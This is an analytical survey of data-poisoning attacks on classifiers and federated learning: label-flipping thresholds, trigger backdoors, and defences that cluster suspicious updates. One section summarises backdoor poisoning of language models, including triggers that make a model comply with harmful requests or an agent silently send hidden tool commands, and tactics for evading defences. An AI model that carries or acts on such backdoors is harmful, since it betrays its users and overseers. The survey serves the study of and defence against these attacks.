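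The two linear models lost between 5 and 7 points. They separate any two classes with a single straight boundary, so they can't take a separate majority for each group of lookalikes. A wrong label anywhere can shift that boundary, even in places where every other label is right. Low flip fractions can therefore harm such models more than the threshold suggests.

The table's estimate can be far off, as the 8-to-3 attack by Muñoz-González and colleagues shows. Their 1,000 training images would contain about 100 8s, so going by the table, an attacker who adds ordinary mislabelled 8s to a well-separated class needs about 100 of them. The attack raised the error rate on 8s by 30 percentage points with at most 40 images, only some of which started out as 8s. It targeted a linear model and also optimised the pixels, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

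Deep neural networks can draw much more flexible boundaries. Lu and colleagues concluded in 2022 that these networks appear robust to label flipping, and that attackers who know only the training data often fail against them. But the attacks they considered aim to lower overall accuracy. Neither they nor Khan and Abusaqer tested networks with all the wrong labels going from one class to another, as in the truck-to-car relabelling that Dahme tried on vehicle sounds. The vote count suggests that the robustness results don't apply to such attacks, since flips in one direction need only 50% of a well-separated class instead of 90%.

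### Classifiers that memorise

A large enough network can fit nearly every training sample, including the mislabelled ones. The extreme case is a classifier that gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture. If an attacker flips the labels of a random 20% of a well-separated class, such as trucks, the training picture most similar to a new truck has the wrong label 20% of the time. The attack success rate is then 20%, whereas it would be 0% under the majority rule. If the attacker flips 60% of the labels, the success rate is 60%, rather than the 100% expected under that rule.

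Memorising therefore makes errors rise linearly with the share of labels flipped, instead of jumping suddenly at 50%. This helps an attacker who can flip only a few labels and needs only a few errors, but hinders one who wants the whole class misclassified. A trained network probably behaves somewhere between these two cases, because it memorises some samples but also learns what trucks have in common.

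Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that five mislabelled images can make a face recogniser memorise one photo as the wrong person. Their dataset had about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, taken from online videos. To make the recogniser mistake Alice for Bob, they made five copies of one photo of Alice, adding slight random noise that changed each colour value by at most 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. They labelled the copies "Bob" and added them to the training set.

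The recogniser then identified the original photo and all 20 new noisy copies as Bob. This worked in all ten repetitions, each with a randomly chosen photo and wrong name. Accuracy on clean test images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for the clean model.

Every successful test image was a copy of the photo that Chen and colleagues had poisoned. They report no test on other photos of the same person, so the result does not show that five samples are enough to make a classifier mistake one person for another. Other images that they tried as a check produced no such errors. They repeated the attack with their own photos of five people, again with complete success, but they tested it the same way. In the terms used so far, this is an attack on one known input that tolerates a little noise, not class-to-class poisoning.

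The majority rule can still explain it if the group of lookalikes is small enough. Probably no other training image was within a few brightness levels of that photo at every pixel, so the group contained only the five copies, which all had the same label. A different photo of Alice, with different lighting and another expression, is in a group with hundreds of correctly labelled photos.

Chen and colleagues used a trigger attack to make the recogniser misidentify people in photos it had never seen, but only when those people wore a certain pair of glasses. With digitally added glasses, 57 poisoned samples gave a success rate of about 90%. With real sunglasses, they trained on photos of four people and tested on a fifth. For two of the five people, 40 poisoned samples were enough for the attack to work on every test photo, but for the other three, even 200 were not enough.

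The dataset has about 470 images per person on average, so by the majority rule an attacker would have to flip about 235 labels to make the classifier misidentify Alice in general. That is 0.04% of the images in the dataset, but 47 times as many as Chen and colleagues added.

Their training method would make it harder still. Because some people appeared in many more images than others, each pass through the data used 90 images per name. Suppose Alice and Bob start with 470 images each and the attacker relabels 235 of Alice's as Bob. The 90 images drawn for Alice all come from her 235 remaining images, so they are still labeled correctly. The 90 drawn for Bob come from his 470 real images and the 235 relabeled ones, so about 30 of them show Alice. In each pass, the classifier therefore trains on about three correctly labeled pictures of Alice for every mislabeled one, although the attacker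 relabeled half of her images.

Balancing the classes would also protect the rare class of 200 samples. If the target class has 5,000 samples and the developer repeats samples until each label occurs equally often, the 100 trucks that kept their labels each appear about 50 times as often as the 100 that lost them. The wrong labels could not outnumber the correct ones while any correct ones remained. The class could still be vulnerable, because a classifier that repeatedly sees the same few trucks may learn to recognise only those. But an attacker can't count on 100 flips being enough without knowing how the developer weights the classes.

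### Count against percentage

Five images in 600,000 is less than 0.001%, and recent work on language models has found that even smaller fractions can be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

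Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned samples worked. They conclude that researchers should measure such attacks by the number of poisoned samples, not their percentage.

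*SilentCall* (2026) supports this with 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The attack was meant to make an AI agent send a hidden command to an outside tool when it encountered a trigger. It never reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even in runs where 750 examples were 49% of the data. It usually reached that rate with about 1,000 or more.

To make a classifier mistake one whole class for another, an attacker needs more wrong labels as the dataset grows, whereas a few hundred poisoned examples can be enough for a trigger-phrase attack however large the dataset. Clean text hardly ever contains the trigger phrase, so the developer can add billions of words without contradicting the poison. But every correctly labelled truck contradicts the trucks mislabelled as cars. If the developer collects ten times as much data of every class, the source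 class grows from 5,000 to 50,000 examples and the attacker must flip 25,000 labels instead of 2,500.

Khan and Abusaqer's experiment shows the contrast within the same classifiers. As well as flipping labels, they put a small white square in the corner of some training images and labelled those images as class 0, so nearly every training image with a square in that corner had the attacker's label. With 5% of the data poisoned (400 images), all three classifiers assigned at least 96.7% of test images from other classes to class 0 once the square was added. These included the random forest, which 1,600 random flips had barely affected.

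Souly and colleagues tested what they call "a narrow subset of backdoors" and leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned data. Making a classifier misread every truck, in any light and from any side, without a trigger, is well outside what they tested.

A percentage of the whole dataset is also a poor guide to class-to-class poisoning. If the developer adds a million pictures of cats and dogs but no trucks, the attacker still needs 2,500 flips, although the poisoning rate has dropped from 5% to about 0.24%. The number of flips should always be compared with the size of the source class. If that class stays small while the rest of the dataset grows, as with a rare disease, the number of flips needed does stay constant, though for a different reason than in language models.

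An attack's success depends on which examples are poisoned as well as how many. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples the same, and changed only the choice of examples. The success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. These were trigger attacks on a language model with 8 billion parameters, but the lesson for testing also applies to label flips. A developer who tests a classifier by flipping labels at random may greatly underestimate the damage an attacker could do by choosing which labels to flip.

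The failures in *SilentCall* suggest that the majority rule may not hold for the smallest classes. Those runs had nearly as many poisoned examples as clean ones, but the model still didn't learn the trigger reliably, apparently because there were too few poisoned examples. In a class of 20 samples, the majority rule requires only ten flips. Ten are probably too few to teach a network that these samples are cars, but the network may also struggle to learn the class from the ten correct labels that are left.

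## Poisoning by participants in shared training

Someone who edits a label file leaves the wrong labels where the developer could find them. In federated learning, the developer never sees the labels, because they stay with the participants, which may be phones, hospitals or smart electricity meters. A central server runs the training in rounds:

1. The server picks some of the participants and sends them the current parameters of the shared model.
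2. Each of them trains the model on its own data, for one pass or a few, which changes the parameters slightly.
3. Each sends its new parameters back to the server.
4. The server averages the parameters, and the average becomes the shared model for the next round.

If the *k* participants in a round return the parameters *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, the new shared model is

*w* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ) ÷ *k*

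Some servers give more weight to participants with more samples. A malicious participant can poison the model without interfering with this process, by relabeling their own truck samples as cars and then training and reporting results like everyone else. They don't need to know what kind of model is being trained.

This attacker is limited by how many participants they control. Suppose 50 participants each hold 100 truck images, for a total of 5,000. One malicious participant can flip 100 labels, or 2% of the class, so flipping 40% takes 20 participants. An attacker can get them by registering their own devices, breaking into other people's, or paying the owners. In a system with a million phones, controlling even 10% would require 100,000.

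Averaging also limits each participant's influence. In a round with five participants, each has a fifth of the influence, and those the server did not pick have none. The effect of an attack therefore also depends on how often the malicious participants take part, and when.

### Fifty participants, some of them malicious

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. They divided each training set evenly and at random among 50 participants, and the server picked 5 of them in each of 200 rounds. Each malicious participant relabelled all of their source-class images as the target class. Because everyone held the same mix of images, the flip fraction for the whole class equalled the share of malicious participants. The networks were small, and the one for CIFAR-10 reached only 79.9% accuracy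 when trained centrally on clean data, so the exact figures are of historical interest.

For each dataset, the researchers chose one pair of classes that a clean model often confused, one that it rarely confused, and one in between. The table shows how many percentage points source-class recall fell for different shares of malicious participants, averaged over ten runs.

| Source and target class | Baseline confusion | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
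|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane to bird | 1.6% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 48.3 | 73.0 | 70.5 |
| Automobile to truck | 5.6% | 0.7 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 36.3 | 49.2 | 54.7 |
| Dog to cat | 20.0% | 0.0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Trouser to dress | 1.8% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 42.0 |
| Coat to shirt | 5.1% | 0.6 | 7.2 | 16.0 | 29.2 | 28.7 | 37.1 | 58.9 |
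| Shirt to T-shirt | 11.8% | −1.0 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 39.0 | 43.4 |

With 40% of participants malicious, the model classified none of the test dogs correctly, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs make up a tenth of the test images, and the clean model had classified 69.2% of them correctly, so this loss alone would have lowered accuracy by 6.9 points. Because accuracy fell by only 3.9 points, the recall of the other classes must have risen by about 30 points in total. Most of that gain was probably in cats, since a model that never predicts "dog" can't mistake a cat for one.

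When 10% of participants were malicious, the damage was small and mostly confined to the source and target classes. Recall for the three CIFAR-10 source classes fell by a little over 6 points, and recall for the target classes rose by 1.6 to 3 points. The combined change for the eight uninvolved classes was at most 0.34 points, and for Fashion-MNIST it was at most 0.2 points. Tolpegin and colleagues did not report the attack success rate, so these figures don't show directly how many of the newly misclassified dogs were classified as cats. They probably were, though, because participants had labelled dogs only as dogs or cats.

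The pair that a clean model confuses most was not reliably the easiest to attack. Airplanes and birds were the least confused CIFAR-10 pair, but airplanes lost the most recall at four of the seven levels, while dogs did so at only two. However, this is only weak evidence that the least confused pairs are the most vulnerable. At 40% and 50%, dogs had lost all their recall, and airplanes could lose more because they started with more. At 2%, the difference was about a point. At 10%, airplanes lost 10.2 points and dogs 7.9, but the losses were 6.3 and 6.1 in the comparison that covers every class, which apparently used the same settings.

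### The last rounds matter most

With 5 malicious participants among 50, and 5 places in a round, the chance that the server picks only honest ones is

45/50 × 44/49 × 43/48 × 42/47 × 41/46 ≈ 0.58

About 42% of rounds include at least one malicious participant, but only about one round in 200 includes three or more, enough for a majority.

Tolpegin and colleagues tested the effect of timing by letting malicious participants take part only before round 75, or only from round 75 onwards. After early poisoning, source-class recall quickly recovered to about the level it would have reached without an attack, although a few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds.

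Late poisoning made source-class recall fluctuate sharply from round to round. When a round had three or four more malicious participants than the one before, recall could fall by 40 or even 60 points, and it could rise as steeply when they dropped out. The final recall therefore depended heavily on who was in the last round. If that round included at least one malicious participant, final recall was on average 12.08 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 24.46 points lower for Fashion-MNIST than if it included none. The gap ranged from under 9 points for airplanes to 38 for coats.

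This changes how to read the average losses in the table. A 42% chance of losing 38 points of recall for coats works out at an average of 16 points, which is the loss in the table at 10% malicious. But a developer trains one model, not an average of ten, and that model would probably lose either much more than 16 points or almost nothing. (The same calculation gives 6.6 points for dogs, close to the 7.9 in the table, but it fits airplanes poorly.)

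A single participant can do so much in one round because a model that is already good gives honest participants little to correct. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, derive how hard each label pushes on the model's scores. For the usual loss function, the push on a class's score is

error = probability the model gives the class − 1 if the label names that class, or − 0 if it does not

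Training raises a class's score when the error on it is negative and lowers the score when the error is positive. Suppose the model gives a picture of a dog a 90% probability of "dog". For an honest participant, who labels the picture "dog", the error on "dog" is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so training raises that score. For a malicious participant, who labels it "cat", the error on "dog" is 0.9 − 0 = +0.9, so training lowers the score nine times as strongly as the honest participant's data raises it.

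With one malicious participant in a round of five, the errors on "dog" add up to 4 × (−0.1) + 0.9 = +0.5, so the model's probability for "dog" falls. As it falls, the honest participants' updates push it up more strongly. The two effects balance at 80%, where the model still gives the right answer. By this calculation, the attacker needs half the participants to make "cat" the more likely answer, the same threshold as for flipped labels in a single dataset.

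In the experiment, the dog class did worse than that, with its recall falling to zero when only 40% of participants were malicious. One reason may be that each participant makes a full pass through their data before the server averages the results, so a malicious participant can move the parameters far past the balance point. The share of malicious participants also varies from round to round. When 20 of the 50 participants are malicious, about 31% of rounds have a malicious majority.

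An attacker can raise the chance that its devices are selected for training by keeping them available when others are not. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, used a phone for federated training only if it was plugged in and connected to Wi-Fi, which leaves out many people's phones during the day. An attacker can keep phones plugged in around the clock. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this from round 75 by giving each of the five places in a round to a malicious participant with a probability of 60% to 90%. At 60%, malicious participants hold a majority in about 68% of rounds, compared with 0.5% when the server picks at random. With at least 10% of all participants malicious, source-class recall could drop by more than 20 points on average over the last 125 rounds. With 2% or 4%, availability made little difference, because one or two devices can't fill five places.

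The quick recovery also suggests that, as a simple precaution, a developer who can vouch for a few of the participants could run the last rounds with those alone. Nobody in the 2020 study tried this, and a handful of trusted participants might not have enough data to keep the model accurate, but a last round with only honest participants was enough to bring dog recall back to 73%.

### Looking for flipped labels in the updates

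The server can't inspect participants' labels, but it can inspect the parameters they return. The last layer of a classifier has one output node for each class, and each node computes the score for its class from its own parameters. A participant who has labelled all their dogs "cat" will change the parameters of the "dog" node differently from everyone else.

Tolpegin and colleagues built a defence designed to identify malicious updates. For each update, they subtracted the shared model's parameters from the participant's and kept only the differences for the source class's output node. They collected these differences over many rounds, put them on a common scale, and reduced each update to two numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. On a plot of the two numbers, the malicious updates formed a separate cluster, even when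 only one participant in 50 was malicious. A server that doesn't know which class is under attack can repeat the procedure for every class.

The procedure ends with a plot, so somebody still has to decide which cluster is malicious. That is easy when one cluster is much smaller, but harder when the attacker controls nearly half the participants.

Jebreel and colleagues showed why it helps to look at so few parameters. They had one participant train a CIFAR-10 network with about 11 million parameters twice, once with correct labels and once with all cats labelled as dogs, and compared the two updates.

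| Part of the update | Size, honest | Size, flipped | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.4° |
| Output layer | 72.9 | 100.2 | 69° |
| Nodes for the source and target classes | 23.4 | 64.4 | 115° |
| Nodes for the other eight classes | 55.3 | 66.0 | 18° |

Across all parameters, the two updates are nearly identical, so a server that compares whole updates could hardly tell them apart. At the source and target nodes, the flipped update is almost three times as large as the other, and the angle between them is above 90°, so it points partly in the opposite direction. The early layers of an image network mostly detect features that many classes share, so one participant's few hundred wrong labels barely affect them.

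The defence also identifies the attack's source and target classes, which don't need to be specified in advance. Honest and malicious participants keep pushing the output nodes for these two classes in opposite directions, so the errors there stay large while those for other classes shrink. In each round, the server adds up the size of the updates at each output node and takes the two nodes with the largest totals as the likely source and target. It then sorts the participants into two clusters by their updates to those nodes and has to decide which cluster to discard.

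To decide which of two clusters of updates is malicious, Jebreel and colleagues rely on malicious updates being more alike than honest ones. For each member of a cluster, the server finds the largest angle to any other member. It averages these angles, multiplies the average by the cluster's share of the participants, and discards the cluster with the lower score. Suppose 14 honest updates have an average largest angle of 80° and 6 malicious ones have 30°. The scores are 0.7 × 80 = 56 and 0.3 × 30 = 9, so the server discards the malicious updates. With ten of each, the scores would be 40 and 15, and it would still discard the malicious ones. Because the method always makes two clusters and drops one, it also discards honest updates in rounds with no attacker.

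In tests on equally distributed data, the new defence's advantage depended on the task. When malicious participants relabelled MNIST 7s as 1s, almost every defence worked until 40% of the 100 participants were malicious, and even plain averaging did well. When dogs were relabelled as cats in the large CIFAR-10 network, with 20 participants, the defences that compare whole updates got worse as the malicious share rose, while the new one kept working up to 50%. A good result on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

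### When honest participants hold different data

In practice, participants rarely hold the same mix of classes. For example, one hospital may see many cases of a disease that another never sees. These differences help the attacker in two ways.

Attackers may need fewer malicious participants when the participants hold different kinds of data. In one experiment by Jebreel and colleagues, each of 100 participants held images of only one digit, and 10 of them held 7s. Four malicious participants from that group made up 4% of all participants but controlled 40% of the 7s. The share of participants who are malicious therefore measures the attacker's strength only if everyone holds similar data. Otherwise, the attacker's strength depends on the share of the source class that the malicious participants hold, as it does in a single dataset.

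Unequal data also makes honest updates look suspicious. A participant with many images of cats and none of dogs will send an update that raises the score for "cat" and lowers the score for "dog", even if no labels were flipped. In the experiment where each participant held one digit, the malicious participants, who had labelled all their 7s as 1s, sent updates very similar to those of honest participants who held 1s.

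Jebreel and colleagues point out that Tolpegin and colleagues tested their defence only on data spread evenly among participants. Jebreel and colleagues tested their own defence on data divided with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to give each participant a random mix of classes. A lower value of the distribution's parameter, alpha, concentrates each participant's data in fewer classes. They used an alpha of 1, which they call mild. With CIFAR-10 divided this way, neither the whole updates nor the output layer separated honest from malicious participants well. The source and target nodes still did, and Jebreel and colleagues' defence kept working with up to half the participants malicious.

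When each participant held only one digit, the server needed a different procedure. It lets the clustering algorithm choose the number of groups, looks for two groups whose updates are largest at the same node, and discards the smaller group. It also discards any update that fits no group. This protected the 7s without excluding any honest participants, but only on MNIST, and it assumes that there are fewer malicious participants than honest holders of the target class. The server also has to know how unequal the participants' data is before it can choose a procedure. The researchers suggest several ways to find out, including asking participants which classes they hold, though a malicious participant could lie.

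Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, compared both defences with a new one of their own, using 20 participants and an alpha of 1 for the unequal case. With 40% malicious, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over the course of training was:

| Defence | Equal data | Unequal data |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| Median of each parameter | 63.9% | 60.9% |
| Tolpegin and colleagues | 70.3% | 53.6% |
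| Jebreel and colleagues | 70.0% | 64.6% |
| AntiFLipper | 70.1% | 68.2% |

The 2020 defence was the best of these on equal data, but on unequal data it was hardly better than no defence, and even taking the median of each parameter worked better. Jebreel and colleagues' defence lost about 5 points on unequal data. Unequal data can also lower accuracy without an attack, so a drop may not be entirely due to the defence failing. On MNIST, both defences stayed near 97% on equal and unequal data.

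The malicious participants swapped all ten labels in pairs, so that dogs became deer and deer became dogs, instead of relabelling one class as another, and Rahman and colleagues measured only overall accuracy. The difference matters most for their own method, in which each participant reports how accurate the shared model is on their own labels. Someone who has swapped every label will report an accuracy near zero once the model is good, but someone who has relabelled only the trucks, a tenth of their data, will report at most about 10 points less than they would with correct labels. An honest participant with difficult pictures could easily report the same drop. The method also needs software that participants can't tamper with, since a false report would defeat it. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that partial flips and persistently unusual honest data can both cause errors.

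*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) did measure source-class recall under a class-to-class attack. The researchers used 50 participants, with half taking part in each round, and divided the data more unevenly than in the tests above (alpha of 0.5). They compared GShield with four older defences that assess whole updates or each parameter separately, but not with those of Tolpegin or Jebreel and their colleagues. On one of two network-traffic datasets (the paper's text and table differ on which), when 25% of participants were malicious, source-class recall fell below 1% under all four older defences but was 77% with GShield. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of a model's positive answers that are correct, was about 0.71 under the older defences and 0.88 with GShield.

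Those figures come from the worst case. On Fashion-MNIST, with the same share of malicious participants and the same number of attack-free opening rounds, recall under the older defences was between 80% and 89%, and GShield raised it only to 92%. On the network-traffic data with five attack-free rounds, recall under each older defence was higher when 10% of participants were malicious than when 5% were. More attackers should not help the model, so chance probably had a large effect, perhaps through which participants were malicious and what data they held. A single recall figure for unequal data is therefore probably less reliable than the ten-run averages of 2020.

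GShield's advantage comes partly from assuming that nobody attacks during the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds. The server uses those rounds to learn how similar honest updates usually are to one another, and later rejects updates that fall too far outside that range. The 2020 results suggest that attackers have little reason to poison the early rounds of an undefended system, because the damage fades. They would have a reason to do so against GShield, since poisoned updates in those rounds could distort the range the server learns. Sameera and colleagues introduced malicious participants only after the opening rounds, so their experiments don't test this.

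These tests also don't cover attackers who change more than the labels in their data. Zhang and Sikdar (2025), in *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning*, report a class-to-class attack that can get past a server's filter for unusual updates while preserving accuracy on the other classes, even when the data is unbalanced.

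## Which source and target classes are vulnerable

An attacker has to choose a source class and a target class. A dataset with ten classes has 90 such ordered pairs, and one with 1,000 classes has 999,000. An attacker may pick a pair because the error does harm, because it is easy to cause, or because nobody is likely to notice the error.

Attackers often have a fixed source class but will accept any of several target classes. Sun, Ochiai and Sakuma (2022) describe this case in *Semi-Targeted Model Poisoning Attack on Federated Learning via Backward Error Analysis*. For example, a spammer wants spam to pass as any kind of legitimate mail, and someone on a blacklist wants a face recogniser to take them for anyone who isn't on it. Such attackers can pick the most effective target class, so they do at least as well as those committed to a single target.

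### Harm, ease and concealment

The camera that keeps trucks off a weak bridge shows how these reasons can conflict. Trucks probably look more like buses than like cars, so truck-to-bus may be the easiest error to cause, but it wouldn't help the attacker if the barrier stops buses too. Truck-to-bicycle would open the barrier, but a truck labelled "bicycle" would stand out in the log. Car-to-truck may be as easy as truck-to-car, but drivers stuck at the barrier would soon complain. Truck-to-car may not be the easiest error, but it would let trucks through and look plausible in the log. If trucks are also rare, as in Dahme's recordings, where they make up about 3% of the training data, misclassifying them hardly affects overall accuracy.

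Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured a conflict on CIFAR-10 between how easily an attack succeeds and how well it stays hidden. They studied a trigger attack that changes only labels. The attacker chooses 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels to flip so that the trained network misclassifies source-class images that carry a faint wave pattern, although no training image carries it. The attack worked on 99.7% of trucks with the pattern when the target class was deer, and on 94.7% of dogs with the pattern when the target class was cat.

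Dey and Islam then checked the labels before training. They ran every image through a public image network that had not been trained on these labels, and deleted the 6% or so of images that most resembled the average member of a class other than the one on their label. After retraining, the success rate was 0.2% for trucks and deer but 24.3% for dogs and cats, though about 6 points of the dog and cat figure would occur with clean labels. A dog labelled "cat" may not stand out the way a truck labelled "deer" does. An attacker would prefer dogs and cats if they expected a check, and would slightly prefer trucks and deer if they didn't.

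### The case for similar classes

Many people would expect similar classes to be the easiest to attack. The flip threshold provides an argument for this:

1. If two classes are similar, many members of the source class have lookalikes in the target class.
2. The more of a sample's lookalikes already carry the target label, the fewer flips it takes to give that label a majority.
3. The trained classifier follows the majority label among lookalikes.
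4. So the same flip fraction makes the classifier misread more of the source class when the two classes are similar.

The second premise follows from arithmetic. As the target's share of the lookalikes rises from 0% to 40%, the threshold falls from half the class to a sixth. The third premise is only roughly true, because linear models can't fit local majorities and large networks memorise some samples.

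The first premise is the weakest, because two classes can be similar without overlapping. Dogs and cats both have fur and four legs, but people rarely confuse them, and a good classifier may not either. Dey and Islam used their public network to make a rough count of the overlap. For each of 5,000 dogs, they found the 20 training images that the network treats as most similar. For 265 dogs (5.3%), at least half of these images were cats, the highest count of all 90 pairs. The next three were truck-to-car (83), cat-to-dog (82) and car-to-truck (72). For 29 pairs the count was zero.

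These counts leave out dogs whose lookalikes include a large minority of cats, and those dogs would also have a lower threshold. Still, the counts suggest that the threshold is not far below 50% for most images and most pairs, at least when the classifier separates images as well as this network does. Similarity should therefore matter most when the classifier is weak or the attacker can flip only a few labels.

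A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, before it scores the classes. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) argues that the network can more easily learn to confuse two classes whose features are close together. This argument doesn't require the classes to share lookalikes. Sun and colleagues add that a target class close to the source needs only a small change to the model, which is more likely to survive averaging with honest updates.

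Sun and colleagues tested this with 100 participants, and the server picked 10 per round. The attack began once the shared model had stopped improving. Malicious participants relabelled their source-class images, trained on them, and scaled their updates down to the size of an honest participant's update. In one version, they chose the target class whose average features were nearest to those of the source class. For comparison, the researchers averaged the results of the same attack across different target classes. The table shows attack success rates.

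| Dataset | 1% malicious, average target | 1% malicious, nearest target | 10% malicious, average target | 10% malicious, nearest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.1% | 38.7% | 67.8% | 96.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 21.1% | 69.5% | 82.8% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.2% | 46.3% | 55.0% | 65.4% |

The nearest target did better every time. For CIFAR-10, baseline confusion may explain part of the gap, because the network classified only 55% to 71% of images from the other classes correctly. It can't explain much of the gap for MNIST, where that figure was 99%. The researchers used only one source class per dataset and reported the highest success rate over 50 rounds, not the final one. The results also don't show that the nearest target is the best of the nine, because the researchers compared it with an average.

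How the attacker measures closeness also matters. Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who has only source-class images and so picks the wrong label that would change the network's last layer the least. On Fashion-MNIST with one malicious participant, this attacker's success rate was 3.7%, against 69.5% for the attacker who compared average features.

### Why airplanes lost more recall than dogs

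The 2020 federated experiments seem to contradict the similarity argument, because airplane and bird, the CIFAR-10 pair that a clean model confused least, often lost the most recall. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* concludes that baseline confusion doesn't necessarily predict how well an attack works.

One explanation is that dogs had less recall to lose. They started at 69.2%, while airplanes started at about 82%, judging by runs that ended with a round of honest participants. With 30% of participants malicious, both classes lost 48 to 50 points, which was 72% of the dogs' recall and 59% of the airplanes'. As a share of starting recall, dogs lost the most at five of the seven levels of attack and airplanes at the other two. But the same adjustment doesn't make the Fashion-MNIST results fit the similarity argument. Shirts, which the clean model most often confused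 with their target, lost the largest share at only one level, while coats did at five.

Recall loss also differs from the attack success rate, which includes images the clean model already mistook for the target class. With 40% malicious, recall fell by 73.0 points for airplanes and 69.2 for dogs. The clean model already mistook 1.6% of airplanes for the target class and 20.0% of dogs for cats. If every newly misread image went to the target class and no other errors changed, the attack success rate would be 1.6% + 73.0% = 74.6% for airplanes and 20.0% + 69.2% = 89.2% for dogs. An attacker would then succeed more often with dogs, even though the poison reduced recall slightly more for airplanes.

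Three pairs out of 90 per dataset is also a very small sample. The pairs differ in more than their baseline confusion, for example in how varied the source class looks and how well the network had learned it. With so few pairs, any of these differences could have produced the order.

Dey and Islam's results are another hint that similarity between classes isn't decisive. In the truck and deer test, 1,297 of the 1,500 flipped labels belonged to trucks, and in the dog and cat test, 1,416 belonged to dogs, so each source class lost just over a quarter of its correct labels. Accuracy on unmarked test images fell by 3.1 points in one case and 3.2 in the other. If similar classes were much easier to confuse, flipping the dog labels should have reduced accuracy more. This evidence is indirect because the attack was designed to plant a trigger and Dey and Islam don't report which classes the errors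 involved.

The 2020 results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues because Sun and colleagues kept the source class fixed and varied the target, whereas each pair in the 2020 experiments had a different source class. Together, the results suggest that once an attacker has settled on a source class, a nearby target is a better choice than a random one. They give little reason to choose the source class by its baseline confusion.

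### Does the direction matter?

The distance between two classes' average features is the same in both directions, so it can't show whether it is easier to make a classifier mistake trucks for cars than cars for trucks. Under the majority rule, one direction can be easier than the other, especially when the classes differ in size.

Suppose a training set has 5,000 trucks and 500 ambulances, and a fifth of each class belongs to one group of lookalikes, so the group has 1,000 trucks and 100 ambulances. Most of the group is labelled "truck", so the classifier already mistakes these ambulances for trucks without any attack. To make it mistake the trucks for ambulances, the attacker must relabel a fraction *q* of the trucks such that

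100 + 1,000*q* > 1,000 × (1 − *q*)

or *q* > 45%. Errors from a small class to a large one are therefore easier to cause than the reverse.

CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size, but Dey and Islam still counted 265 dogs whose lookalikes are mostly cats and only 82 cats whose lookalikes are mostly dogs. The trigger attack nevertheless worked about equally well in both directions. It succeeded on 94.7% of marked dogs and 94.4% of marked cats without a defence, and on 24.3% and 24.4% after the label check. A weaker attack might have revealed a difference, since rates above 94% are too close to 100% for a large one to appear. These results also don't show how plain label flipping would behave.

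### Every pair, one image at a time

Two studies have tested poisoning on every pair of CIFAR-10 classes, but each attack targeted a single test image. In both, the attacker altered training images slightly and left their labels correct.

*MetaPoison* (2020) used a tenth of CIFAR-10 as the training set and altered 10% of it. For each pair of source and target classes, the researchers attacked five test images and trained two models per image. The attack could succeed for every pair. Trucks were the hardest images to move into another class, and "truck" was also the least effective target class. Frogs were the easiest to move, and car, cat, deer, frog and horse tied as the most effective targets. Ten runs per pair are too few to compare pairs precisely, and the ranking of source classes rests on five images from each. The researchers also attacked 20 airplane images with frog as the target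 class. The success rate varied so much between images that they thought the choice of image mattered more than the choice of pair.

*Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) also varies the wrong label on CIFAR-10 and reports that its attack with crafted images worked for every label tested. The poisoned images came from all classes, so this experiment compares target classes rather than source-target pairs.

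Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran 72,000 attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the training data and the type of network, and altered 1% of the training set, or 500 images. They targeted 100 test images from each class, trying each of the nine wrong labels on eight freshly trained models. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave the image the chosen wrong label.

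They chose the images by a stability score that they call ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA. To compute it, they trained clean models from *M* random starting points for *N* passes through the data and checked the model's answer after every pass:

EPA = number of correct answers for this image ÷ (*M* × *N*)

With *M* = 100 and *N* = 40, each image gets 4,000 answers. The idea is that if a model's answer for an image keeps changing during clean training, the image is near a boundary between classes and a little poison can push it across. Half of the images from each class had the class's highest scores and half had its lowest.

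Attacks succeeded on 47.3% of attempts for the most stable planes and 93.8% for the least stable. Poisoning may not account for all of that gap, because the least stable images include some that clean models usually misclassify. For planes picked at random, EPA was a much weaker predictor. Its correlation with the success rate was only −0.14, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. With a different attack method, the correlation was −0.51.

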